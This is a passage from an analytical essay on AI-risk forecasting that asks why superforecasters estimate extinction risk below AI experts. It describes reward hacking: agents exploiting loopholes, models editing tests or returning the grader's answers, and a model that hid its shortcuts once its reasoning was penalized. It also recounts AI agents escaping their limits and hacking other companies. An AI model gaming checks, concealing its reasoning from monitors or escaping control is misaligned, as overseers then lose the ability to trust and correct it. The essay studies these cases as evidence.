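Irpan also passes on stories about badly designed rewards. A coworker was training an agent to navigate a room. The agent usually lost points while it stayed inside, and walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty, so it learned to leave as fast as it could. A friend wanted a simulated robot arm to reach a point above a table. The program defined the point relative to the table, which wasn't fixed in place. The arm learned to knock the table over, which brought the target to the arm. Another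 researcher rewarded a robot hand for driving in a nail, and the hand punched the nail instead of using the hammer. After the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail.

The hammer story is the most useful of the three to a forecaster because it includes an attempted fix that failed. Irpan heard all three secondhand and had not seen videos of any of them. He believed them because reinforcement learning had gone wrong for him too many times.

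OpenAI's post about the boat race annoyed him when it came out, because he thought its point was "blindingly obvious". He changed his mind when he needed an example for his own post and found no better video. His first reaction helps explain why researchers leave so much unsaid. They have little reason to publish what their colleagues already take for granted, so outsiders may never hear it.

The best case for tacit knowledge starts from experience like this. A researcher who has designed rewards for years has watched hundreds of runs go wrong. She has forgotten most of them, but she still expects that the next reward will have a loophole and that closing it will probably open another. Irpan finds it productive, if a bit ridiculous, to imagine the algorithm as a demon that deliberately misreads the reward and looks for the laziest way to satisfy it. A superforecaster can read that description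 and still not expect loopholes the way the researcher does.

Irpan's post also contains a good objection to this argument. "Reward hacking is the exception," he writes. Much more often, an agent settles on a poor way of doing its task and never finds a better one. His example of this more common failure is a simulated two-legged robot that earned points for moving forward quickly and learned to push itself along on its back. Irpan guesses that it first found that falling forward beat standing still, then that a backflip earned a bit more, and by then wriggling was easier to learn than getting up and running.

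Someone who knew AI agents only from lists of reward hacking might think they were cunning, but a researcher in 2018 mostly watched them flail. Irpan was also sick of stories about a superhuman AI that turns everything into paperclips, and saw no need to speculate that far when real examples happened all the time. He knew a great deal about reward hacking, but in 2018 it had not led him to write about extinction.

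All of this was available to the superforecasters. Irpan's post is mostly in plain English and had been online for more than four years when the tournament began.

### Ten cases out of how many?

A public list of cases in which AI agents cheated shows that cheating happens, but not how often. Ten cases could come from a hundred training runs, a rate of 10%, or from a million, a rate of one in 100,000. A company planning 1,000 runs should expect about 100 to go wrong at the first rate and probably none at the second.

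How often repairs fail also matters. Suppose the company notices all 100 cheating agents, corrects each reward once and trains the agents again. If 95 of the corrections work, five agents still cheat, but if half work, 50 still cheat, and some of those may have found tricks that are harder to spot.

Real lists of failures are less informative than the one in this example because they are incomplete. Ten published cases might be the ten funniest out of a thousand, so a forecaster may not know the number of failures any better than the number of runs.

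Published results can hide failures too. Suppose 30% of runs fail, as with Irpan's pendulum, and a team does ten runs and reports the best five. At least five of the ten will work about 95% of the time, so nearly every paper written this way would show only successful runs. Henderson, Islam and colleagues say in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) that it was "not uncommon" for researchers to select their best runs.

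Henderson and colleagues also measured how much luck affects the results. They trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random numbers. They split the runs into two sets of five and averaged each set. The averages differed so much that a standard statistical test gave a *p*-value of 0.0016, which a reader would normally take as strong evidence that the two sets came from different methods.

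The choice of code mattered as well. Henderson and colleagues tested three published implementations of TRPO, a popular algorithm, on the same running task with the same network size. The average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. In principle all three were the same method, so someone who had read only a description of it would not have known which score to expect.

Researchers soon wrote more of this down. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five runs or fewer, and that papers often leave out some of the tricks that make the code work. It then considers how many runs a fair comparison needs. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examines sources of randomness one at a time. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) analyzes the coding details behind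 the differences between versions that Henderson and colleagues had left unexplained. Within about three years, much of what a newcomer would once have learned from colleagues was in print, along with measurements.

Researchers could do the same for reward hacking. A count of the runs that involved cheating and the repairs that failed is at most what Collins calls relational knowledge, because anyone who keeps records can put it in a table. Deciding what counts as cheating takes some judgment, and two researchers might disagree about a borderline case, but they could publish those cases too.

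So the part of hands-on knowledge that would help a forecaster most is mostly unreported, not tacit. This weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation.

### When does experience produce good judgment?

Even with the rates in print, a researcher might still have a feel for which rewards will fail. Whether anyone should trust that feel depends on how she acquired it. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuition works well. The two psychologists examined their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they mostly agreed. They conclude that people develop reliable intuition only if their surroundings are regular enough to offer dependable cues and they have had a real chance to learn those cues through practice and good feedback. People's confidence in their intuition is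 a poor guide to whether it is right.

One of their examples is close to what defenders of tacit knowledge have in mind. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified a set of cues, which they later turned into a training program for new nurses. Some of the cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses' knowledge had been tacit and correct, and skilled interviewers could still put much of it into words. Asking the nurses for a number and a short written rationale, which is roughly what FRI asked of its experts, would not have revealed much.

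People can also have good intuition about one part of their job and bad intuition about another. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the norm. Auditors may be good at judging unpaid bills but much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

Debugging a reward meets the two conditions fairly well. Results often arrive within hours or days, a researcher may see hundreds of them in a year, and cheating has causes that she can learn to recognize. But the feedback is less reliable than it looks. Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of runs, and she makes a change to the reward that has no effect at all. She then trains the agent five more times. The chance that it never cheats is

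$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

so she will probably see no cheating and conclude that her change worked. After a few years of this, she could have a strong and mistaken feel for which repairs last. In this example the mistake would make her too relaxed.

She could also err in the other direction. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to get typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he gave them the disease because he did not wash his hands between patients. A researcher who searches hardest for cheating in the rewards she distrusts has a milder version of his problem. She will find more cheating there partly because she looked harder, and the extra cases will seem to confirm her instinct.

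Forecasts of human extinction do not meet the conditions. Nobody has learned whether such a forecast was right, so nobody has had the chance to improve. Kahneman and Klein use long-range political forecasting as an example of a task at which experience doesn't help. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

That description may be unfair to the experts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) is a research review by the consultancy Arb and two people who post as technicalities and Misha_Yagudin. In a comment under it, one of the reviewers points out that Tetlock's main experiment compared specialists with people who had doctorates in other areas, and that the experts did far better than undergraduates. On this reading, education helped a great deal but specialist knowledge added little, which still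 counts against the idea that AI experts have a special feel for the year 2100.

But an extinction forecast rests on smaller judgments, and researchers may be good at some of them. For example, they might be able to judge whether a fix that works on today's model will still work on a more capable one, because they can find out within a year or two whether they were right. They get no such practice in judging whether governments would react in time, or whether an AI could reach people in the most remote parts of the Sahara. A superforecaster could therefore reasonably trust researchers on the first question and ignore their opinions on the others.

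### Can researchers predict experiments?

If working in machine learning gave people reliable intuition, they should be good at guessing how experiments turn out. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, removed the results, and asked which idea had scored better on most of the benchmarks used.

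For the human test, Wen and colleagues chose 45 pairs from five areas of language-model research and recruited 25 researchers, five for each area. About two-thirds had published on their assigned topic, and they had written nearly 19 papers on average. They spent about nine minutes on each pair. Wen and colleagues then took a majority vote among the five researchers in each area.

The vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is about what coin tosses would achieve. Wen and colleagues also picked out the most accurate researcher in each area after seeing the results, and those five people together scored 60%. That is no evidence of skill, because picking the best performers afterwards inflates the score. If five people each tossed coins for nine pairs, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average.

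With only 45 pairs, the result doesn't prove that the researchers had no skill. Their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The pairs were also difficult, and nine minutes with a written summary is not much like weeks of working with a system. Predicting which method scores higher is also a different skill from predicting how an agent will cheat. Still, someone who thinks practice gives researchers a dependable feel for what their systems will do would be surprised that these researchers did no better than chance.

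Wen and colleagues also trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for searching older papers. It got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. Without the extra training, the model did about as well as chance. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained for a similar task matched or beat the leading general-purpose models.

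In this field at least, the model learned something from thousands of published results that the experts had not learned from years of practice. It had never run an experiment, so whatever it learned about which ideas work came from text. The regularities were there to find, which meets Kahneman and Klein's first condition. The researchers may not have met the second, because in ordinary work they seldom write down a guess about the outcome of a comparison and then check it. They also often favored an idea for its complicated mathematics when it was the worse one.

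A more direct test of hands-on knowledge would be to give researchers a set of new reward functions and have them predict, before anyone trains an agent, which ones it will exploit. Superforecasters who had read Irpan's essay and Krakovna's list could answer the same questions. If the researchers' predictions were much more accurate, outsiders would have a reason to trust their intuition about rewards.

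### What to do with evidence you cannot inspect

In 2022 the superforecasters had no such test. They knew that the AI experts were more worried and could suppose that the experts had evidence they could not convey. Philosophers have argued about what people in this position should believe.

In a 1996 essay on belief and evidence, Peter van Inwagen described his disagreement with David Lewis, a philosopher he greatly admired. Van Inwagen believed that free will is incompatible with determinism, and Lewis believed the opposite. Each understood the other's arguments. Van Inwagen did not want to conclude that his own belief was unreasonable. His best guess was that he had some incommunicable insight that Lewis lacked, since he had done all he could to communicate it and Lewis still disagreed.

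An AI expert could say the same about the superforecasters. They have understood her answers to their questions, but they have not spent years watching repairs fail. If van Inwagen is right, she may reasonably keep her estimate of 3%.

Richard Feldman thinks this defense fails. In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, he imagines two people looking out a window at a college lawn. They are equally honest and, as far as they know, have equally good eyesight. One seems to see the dean in the middle of the lawn, and the other sees nobody. Before they speak, each has good reason to believe their own eyes. Once they talk, each knows that something has gone wrong with one of them and has no reason to think it is the other. Feldman says both should suspend judgment.

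He thinks private insights work the same way. If I know that you have an insight too, your insight is evidence for me, even though I can't have it myself. He sums this up as "evidence of evidence is evidence." In his example, two detectives each have good evidence against a different suspect. When each learns that the other's evidence is just as strong, neither can keep believing their own suspect is guilty merely because they found that evidence first.

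By Feldman's argument, a superforecaster should take the experts' worry seriously even without seeing the evidence behind it. But the argument applies to the experts as well. Superforecasters have spent years learning how often alarming predictions turn out wrong, and they may find that knowledge just as hard to put into words. If both sides had equally good private evidence, each should move toward the other's estimate. On a log-odds scale, the midpoint between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1.1%.

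Feldman's argument, though, is about people like those at the window, who are roughly equal in intelligence, reasoning and background knowledge and have no reason to trust one side more. The two groups did not fit this description well. The superforecasters had proven records on short-range questions, and the experts knew more about AI, so each side could find a reason to prefer its own judgment. Feldman would presumably ask whether that reason was a good one, and a record of predicting elections is little evidence that someone would forecast extinction well or badly.

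How far a superforecaster should move depends on what else could explain the experts' worry. Suppose the experts had a 90% chance of being this worried if AI were going to kill everyone, and a 30% chance if it were not. Their worry would then be three times as likely in the first case, and should raise an estimate of 0.38% to about 1.1%. But many of the experts may have chosen their work because they were already afraid. If that raised the 30% to 80%, their worry should raise the estimate only to about 0.43%.

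Insiders as experienced as Hinton and LeCun also disagree with each other, so anyone who defers to unspoken experience has to decide whose experience to trust. Both men could use van Inwagen's defense, which is a good reason not to put much weight on it.

### The analysts with classified information

In a well-known case, volunteer forecasters competed against intelligence analysts who had classified information that the volunteers could not see. The volunteers belonged to the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting competition on world events that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The analysts forecast many of the same events in their own prediction market, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the group's forecast.

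In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepted messages. Many people took this to show that superforecasters beat experts even when the experts have secret information. If that were right, a superforecaster would have had good reason to discount whatever AI researchers knew and could not share.

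Nobody compared a group made up only of superforecasters with the analysts, so the data do not show that superforecasters are more accurate. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, explain that the main study compared the analysts' market with the project's best method on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The project's method was 34.7% more accurate, but its forecasts came from a mixture of ordinary volunteers and superforecasters.

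The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The project gave more weight to people with better records and then pushed the result toward 0% or 100%, an adjustment the analysts' market did not make. Suppose several people each put an event at 70%, for partly different reasons. Together they have more evidence than any one of them, so the group should be more confident, and the formula might turn 70% into 85%. If the event happens, the squared error, a common measure of accuracy, falls from 0.09 to about 0.02, even though the forecasters know no more than before.

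According to the review by technicalities and colleagues, the project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts when each group used its own prediction market. The reviewers conclude that the different methods explain part of the 34.7%. The study's designers had also tried about 20 ways of combining the project's forecasts and featured the one that scored best, although several others came close. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

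Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler have a partial answer. The following year, the project set up a prediction market only for superforecasters, and its accuracy was not significantly different from the winning method's. Since the winning method had beaten the analysts' market the year before, the superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts if both groups had used markets. This is a reasonable guess, but it combines results from different years and questions, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler admit that they have no direct comparison.

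The analysts' forecasts may not have been a good test of expertise, because the analysts chose which questions to answer. A commenter under the review points out that a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the ruble. The same commenter cites experiments in which people gave secret information more weight than public information, as if secrecy made it better. A superforecaster who hears that AI researchers know things they can't share could make the same mistake.

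The episode gives superforecasters less reason to dismiss experts than its reputation suggests. It doesn't give them much reason to defer either, because classified information brought the analysts no visible advantage when both groups used a market. But the questions were about world events that would be settled within months, and secret information may matter more for judging a technology whose developers keep much of their evidence private.

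In March 2022, three months before the tournament began, technicalities and colleagues reported finding only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts in the way they wanted. In that unpublished study, the forecasters won by about 3%. The team thought machine learning might be an exception, where expertise could help significantly, but had only 40% confidence in this. They suggested recruiting machine-learning researchers who were keen on forecasting. Those researchers, and superforecasters who had read the same papers, could forecast how often the next model will cheat and how many repairs will fail. If the same formula were applied to both groups' answers, the result would show whether the researchers knew something the papers had left out.

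## Did estimates rise as more failures were published?

Nobody has run that contest, but the years since 2022 provide a rougher test. Researchers and companies have now published far more about AI failures than the superforecasters could have read during the tournament. If the superforecasters' estimates were low because they lacked these facts, they should have risen as the facts came out. The later surveys are small and their questions differ, but none of them shows superforecasters moving toward the experts' 3%.

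### What came out after 2022

The AI Incident Database held a few hundred incidents in late 2022 and has since passed a thousand. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 new ones in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. These totals are a poor measure of how often AI fails, because many more people were using AI and journalists were writing about it more.

Reports of reward hacking are more useful, and by 2025 they covered paid products. Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a report on the model's tests and known problems, describes how the model sometimes passed software tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem, or by changing the tests. Three months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 wrote such code about two-thirds less often.

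METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published failure rates of the kind that forecasters lacked in 2022. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30% of 128 attempts at a set of research-engineering tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to speed up a program but instead wrote code that found the grader's already calculated answer and returned it. On a broader set of software tasks, o3 cheated in fewer than 1% of more than a thousand attempts, so a forecaster who knew only one of these rates would have badly misjudged the other. METR thinks part of the difference is that o3 could see the scoring code in the first set.

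*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training accident. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for cheating. In one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, which looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google uses the episode to illustrate why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

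This is better evidence of danger than another case like the boat that went in circles, because the apparent fix made the cheating harder to detect. Something similar had happened in a much simpler system, when Charles Ofria's digital organisms stopped copying themselves only while he was testing them. It is also the kind of mishap that researchers used to fix and mention only to colleagues.

The most dramatic failure of 2026 happened outside a test. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), an essay published a year after the book of the same name, describes AI agents that began escaping their limits inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. By July they were hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien campaign against building superhuman AI and describe the agents in very human terms. But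 even a drier account would describe an incident unlike any on record in 2022, when most examples of capable systems pursuing the wrong aim came from games and simulations.

### What superforecasters said later

In April and May 2023, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, FRI asked 22 people about AI risk in an adversarial collaboration. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, counting either extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. But FRI had picked these people because they doubted the danger, so the figure is not evidence that superforecasters in general had become less worried since the tournament.

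METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with FRI in 2025 of ten superforecasters and eight people with experience of AI research or of forecasting AI progress. The superforecasters' median for AI doom by 2100 was 0.15%, but FRI notes in a footnote to its full write-up that it had asked for an "intuitive impression of this risk, rather than develop a detailed forecast." The difference between 0.15% and the tournament's 0.38% does not establish a decline, because the XPT superforecasters who answered FRI's closing survey had themselves dropped to 0.225% with no new evidence to explain it.

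| Survey | Forecasters | Outcome by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Extinction from AI | 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters | Existential catastrophe from AI | 0.12% |
| METR and FRI pilot, 2025 | 10 superforecasters | AI doom, as a quick impression | 0.15% |

Ten responses are enough to suggest that a large rise is unlikely. For the median to be 0.15%, at least five of the ten people must have given 0.15% or less. Suppose the typical superforecaster's estimate had risen to 3%, but one in five still gave 0.15% or less. A random group of ten would then have about a 3% chance of including five or more such people. FRI's ten were not a random sample, and a survey this small could easily miss a rise from 0.38% to, say, 0.6%, but it probably would not miss a rise large enough to close the gap.

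The pilot also shows that superforecasters respond to some evidence about AI. METR and FRI asked how likely it was that AI progress would run at three times its recent pace for two years before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. FRI then asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%, which narrowed the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

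The same did not happen on questions about harm. The survey covered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median estimates were all below 0.5%, while the experts' were all above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed much faster AI progress, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. For example, if one forecaster starts at 0.4% and another at 20%, and both double their estimates, they end at 0.8% and 40%, still a factor of 50 apart.

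So these superforecasters were willing to change their minds about what AI would be able to do. They based their low estimates of harm on technical and physical barriers and the likelihood that people would intervene. A report that a model had cheated on a coding test would not weaken either reason, though evidence that people had tried to intervene and failed might.

### Failures they expect and catastrophes they don't

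In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey that tracks the forecasts of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

One question was whether, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Superforecasters and experts both thought that if it happened, it was as likely to happen by 2035 as later.

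By this measure, the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts. The threshold is low enough that one airliner crash could meet it, and cyberattacks and military uses count as well as malfunctions. FRI did not ask the question in 2022, so the 70% may not represent a change. But forecasters who give it 70% can hardly believe that AI systems work reliably. If superforecasters still think extinction very unlikely, they must doubt that failures on this scale lead to much larger ones.

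FRI's summary of the same round gives the experts' medians for an AI catastrophe, but not the superforecasters'. The definition is close to the tournament's, with the same threshold of 10% of people killed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' overall medians, without any assumption about the speed of progress. They can be compared with those of the XPT's AI experts:

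| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' estimate for 2100 is less than half what it was in 2022, although the published record of failures grew enormously over those four years. Most of that drop probably reflects who FRI asked. The XPT's experts included many people who already worked on existential risk, and a panel with fewer of them would give lower estimates even if nobody had changed their mind. Still, these results don't support the expectation that the new evidence would raise experts' estimates.

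Some people can also become much more alarmed without changing the median. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term." Christiano has seen these systems as closely as almost anyone, but so have some researchers who remain relaxed.

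### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The superforecasters had one good reason to revise their views of AI, which was that they had badly underestimated its progress. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual result on the four AI tests:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
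| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, although even they thought an Olympiad gold by 2025 unlikely. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they follow, and these experts did better because AI happened to advance quickly, rather than because they knew more about it. The tournament's experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, but there they were less accurate. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

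If understanding AI made people both more accurate and more worried, the most accurate forecasters should have given higher estimates of AI risk. They did not, but this is weaker evidence against the knowledge explanation than it seems, because most of the 38 questions scored so far were about subjects such as weapons and energy, and a forecaster could score well without understanding AI. The individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple program that extended current trends, which suggests that their scores reflected little special insight. A comparison limited to AI questions would be more relevant, but four results are too few to rank people by. FRI expects to score more questions in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

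Superforecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Superforecasters in 2025 had already seen the tournament's surprises and still did not adjust enough. They could also be slow to adjust to evidence about AI failures, in which case low estimates in 2025 would not prove that the evidence was weak.

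On longer timescales, though, superforecasters no longer seem to expect advanced AI later than experts do. In the LEAP survey round described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, participants estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100. The superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. In the tournament, which used a different definition of advanced AI, the superforecasters had expected it 14 years later than the experts did. If the two groups still disagree about extinction, differences in their timelines can no longer explain much of that disagreement.

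### Why the test is imperfect

Since 2022, AI has also improved faster than superforecasters expected. That should have raised their estimates even if they had never read about a failure, given that the LEAP experts' estimates for 2100 were five times as high in a world of rapid progress as in a slow one. Faster progress and more published failures both gave superforecasters reason to raise their estimates, which makes it harder to explain why the estimates stayed low.

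Published failures may also have pushed estimates down, because people can act on the warnings they provide. In the 2026 survey, some forecasters thought a catastrophe would not reach 10% of the population because earlier disasters would lead governments to impose safeguards. Both the median expert and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that had already been released. A superforecaster who learned more about AI failures could have become both more worried about the technology and more confident that governments would step in, without changing their estimate of extinction risk.

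News that people already expect should not move them much either. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 thought reports of cheating had a 95% chance of multiplying if AI was eventually going to kill everyone, and a 90% chance if it was not. When the reports arrived, Bayes' rule would raise an estimate of 0.38% only to

$$0.38\% \times \frac{0.95}{0.90} \approx 0.40\%$$

The METR pilot contains an example of this. Participants said they would learn little from a high score on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected AI to achieve it by 2027. If superforecasters had likewise expected AI to keep cheating, their steady estimates make sense. But they would then have already known that AI systems cheat, so the gap would need a more specific explanation.

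The superforecasters gave their 0.15% estimate of extinction risk before Google described its accident. The 2026 survey closed before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies. No later superforecaster estimate of extinction risk is available to show how they responded to that news.

Even a large rise would have been hard to interpret. Models trained to reason at length before they answer, and agents that can hack a company, did not exist during the tournament, so the AI experts of 2022 could not have had private knowledge of how such systems fail. At most, they could have recognized earlier signs of the same problems, such as agents that cheated more as they grew more capable. If superforecasters now raised their estimates because of the Hugging Face attack, they would be responding to an event that the experts had not seen in 2022 either.

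### Readers that have never trained a model

FRI has recently started collecting the same kind of forecast from language models. These models have no laboratory experience, but they are trained on a huge amount of text that probably includes much of the published work on AI failures. If reading about failures is enough to raise a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk, the models' estimates should be high.

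The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reports that on 10 September 2026, the median estimate from four leading AI models for the chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The LEAP experts had given 5% for 2100 on a similar question, and the XPT superforecasters 2.13%. FRI also reports that a model matched superforecasters on FRI's general forecasting benchmark in July, so the models' estimates deserve some attention.

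This fits the idea that the published record as a whole supports more concern than superforecasters showed, but there are other possible explanations. People who fear AI write more about its dangers than people who don't, and a language model may simply reproduce the balance of the text it was trained on. The models' estimates also came three months after the LEAP experts', and the news had become much worse in between. Training on much of the same material evidently doesn't settle the question for models. The models' estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

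### What outsiders still cannot read

Some evidence about AI failures remains inside the companies. Anthropic argued in a report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR reviewed the argument in October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its reviewers saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

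METR still thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." The unpublished examples affected METR's view of one safeguard but did not overturn its overall judgment. They might matter more once models are so capable that keeping the risk low depends on the safeguards.

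METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, is about speed rather than failures. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers cannot check how METR reached its conclusion.

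None of this evidence is tacit knowledge. METR's staff could understand it by reading it, so a superforecaster with the same access could presumably have understood much of it too. Readers outside the companies lack permission to see it. They can still rely on METR's judgment, much as British physicists believed a short magazine note reporting that the Canadian laser worked, but they can't check for themselves how strong the hidden evidence is.

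Companies can also withhold evidence by delaying publication. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, OpenAI's agents reached the internet soon after May 2026, but the company gave only a partial account at the end of July. A METR investigation published in August showed that the incident was much worse than the first announcements had implied. So for about three months, some people at OpenAI knew of a serious failure that outside forecasters could not look up. That delay was only about a month shorter than the tournament.

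A similar gap existed in 2022. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August, two months into the tournament, but did not publish its account of the model's failures until the following March. In footnotes to their October paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton also hinted at unpublished OpenAI findings. An expert who had used GPT-4 early would have known about behavior that no superforecaster could read about, and might not have been free to describe it.

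But few of the tournament's AI experts can have been in that position. FRI recruited from universities and think tanks as well as companies. The median of the 29 extinction forecasts was 3%, so at least 15 experts must have given 3% or more. A handful of insiders with alarming secrets could not have moved the median far by raising their own estimates, however high. To move it further, they would have had to persuade other experts, and the arguments that Karger remembers relied on published estimates such as Toby Ord's, which the superforecasters could also read.
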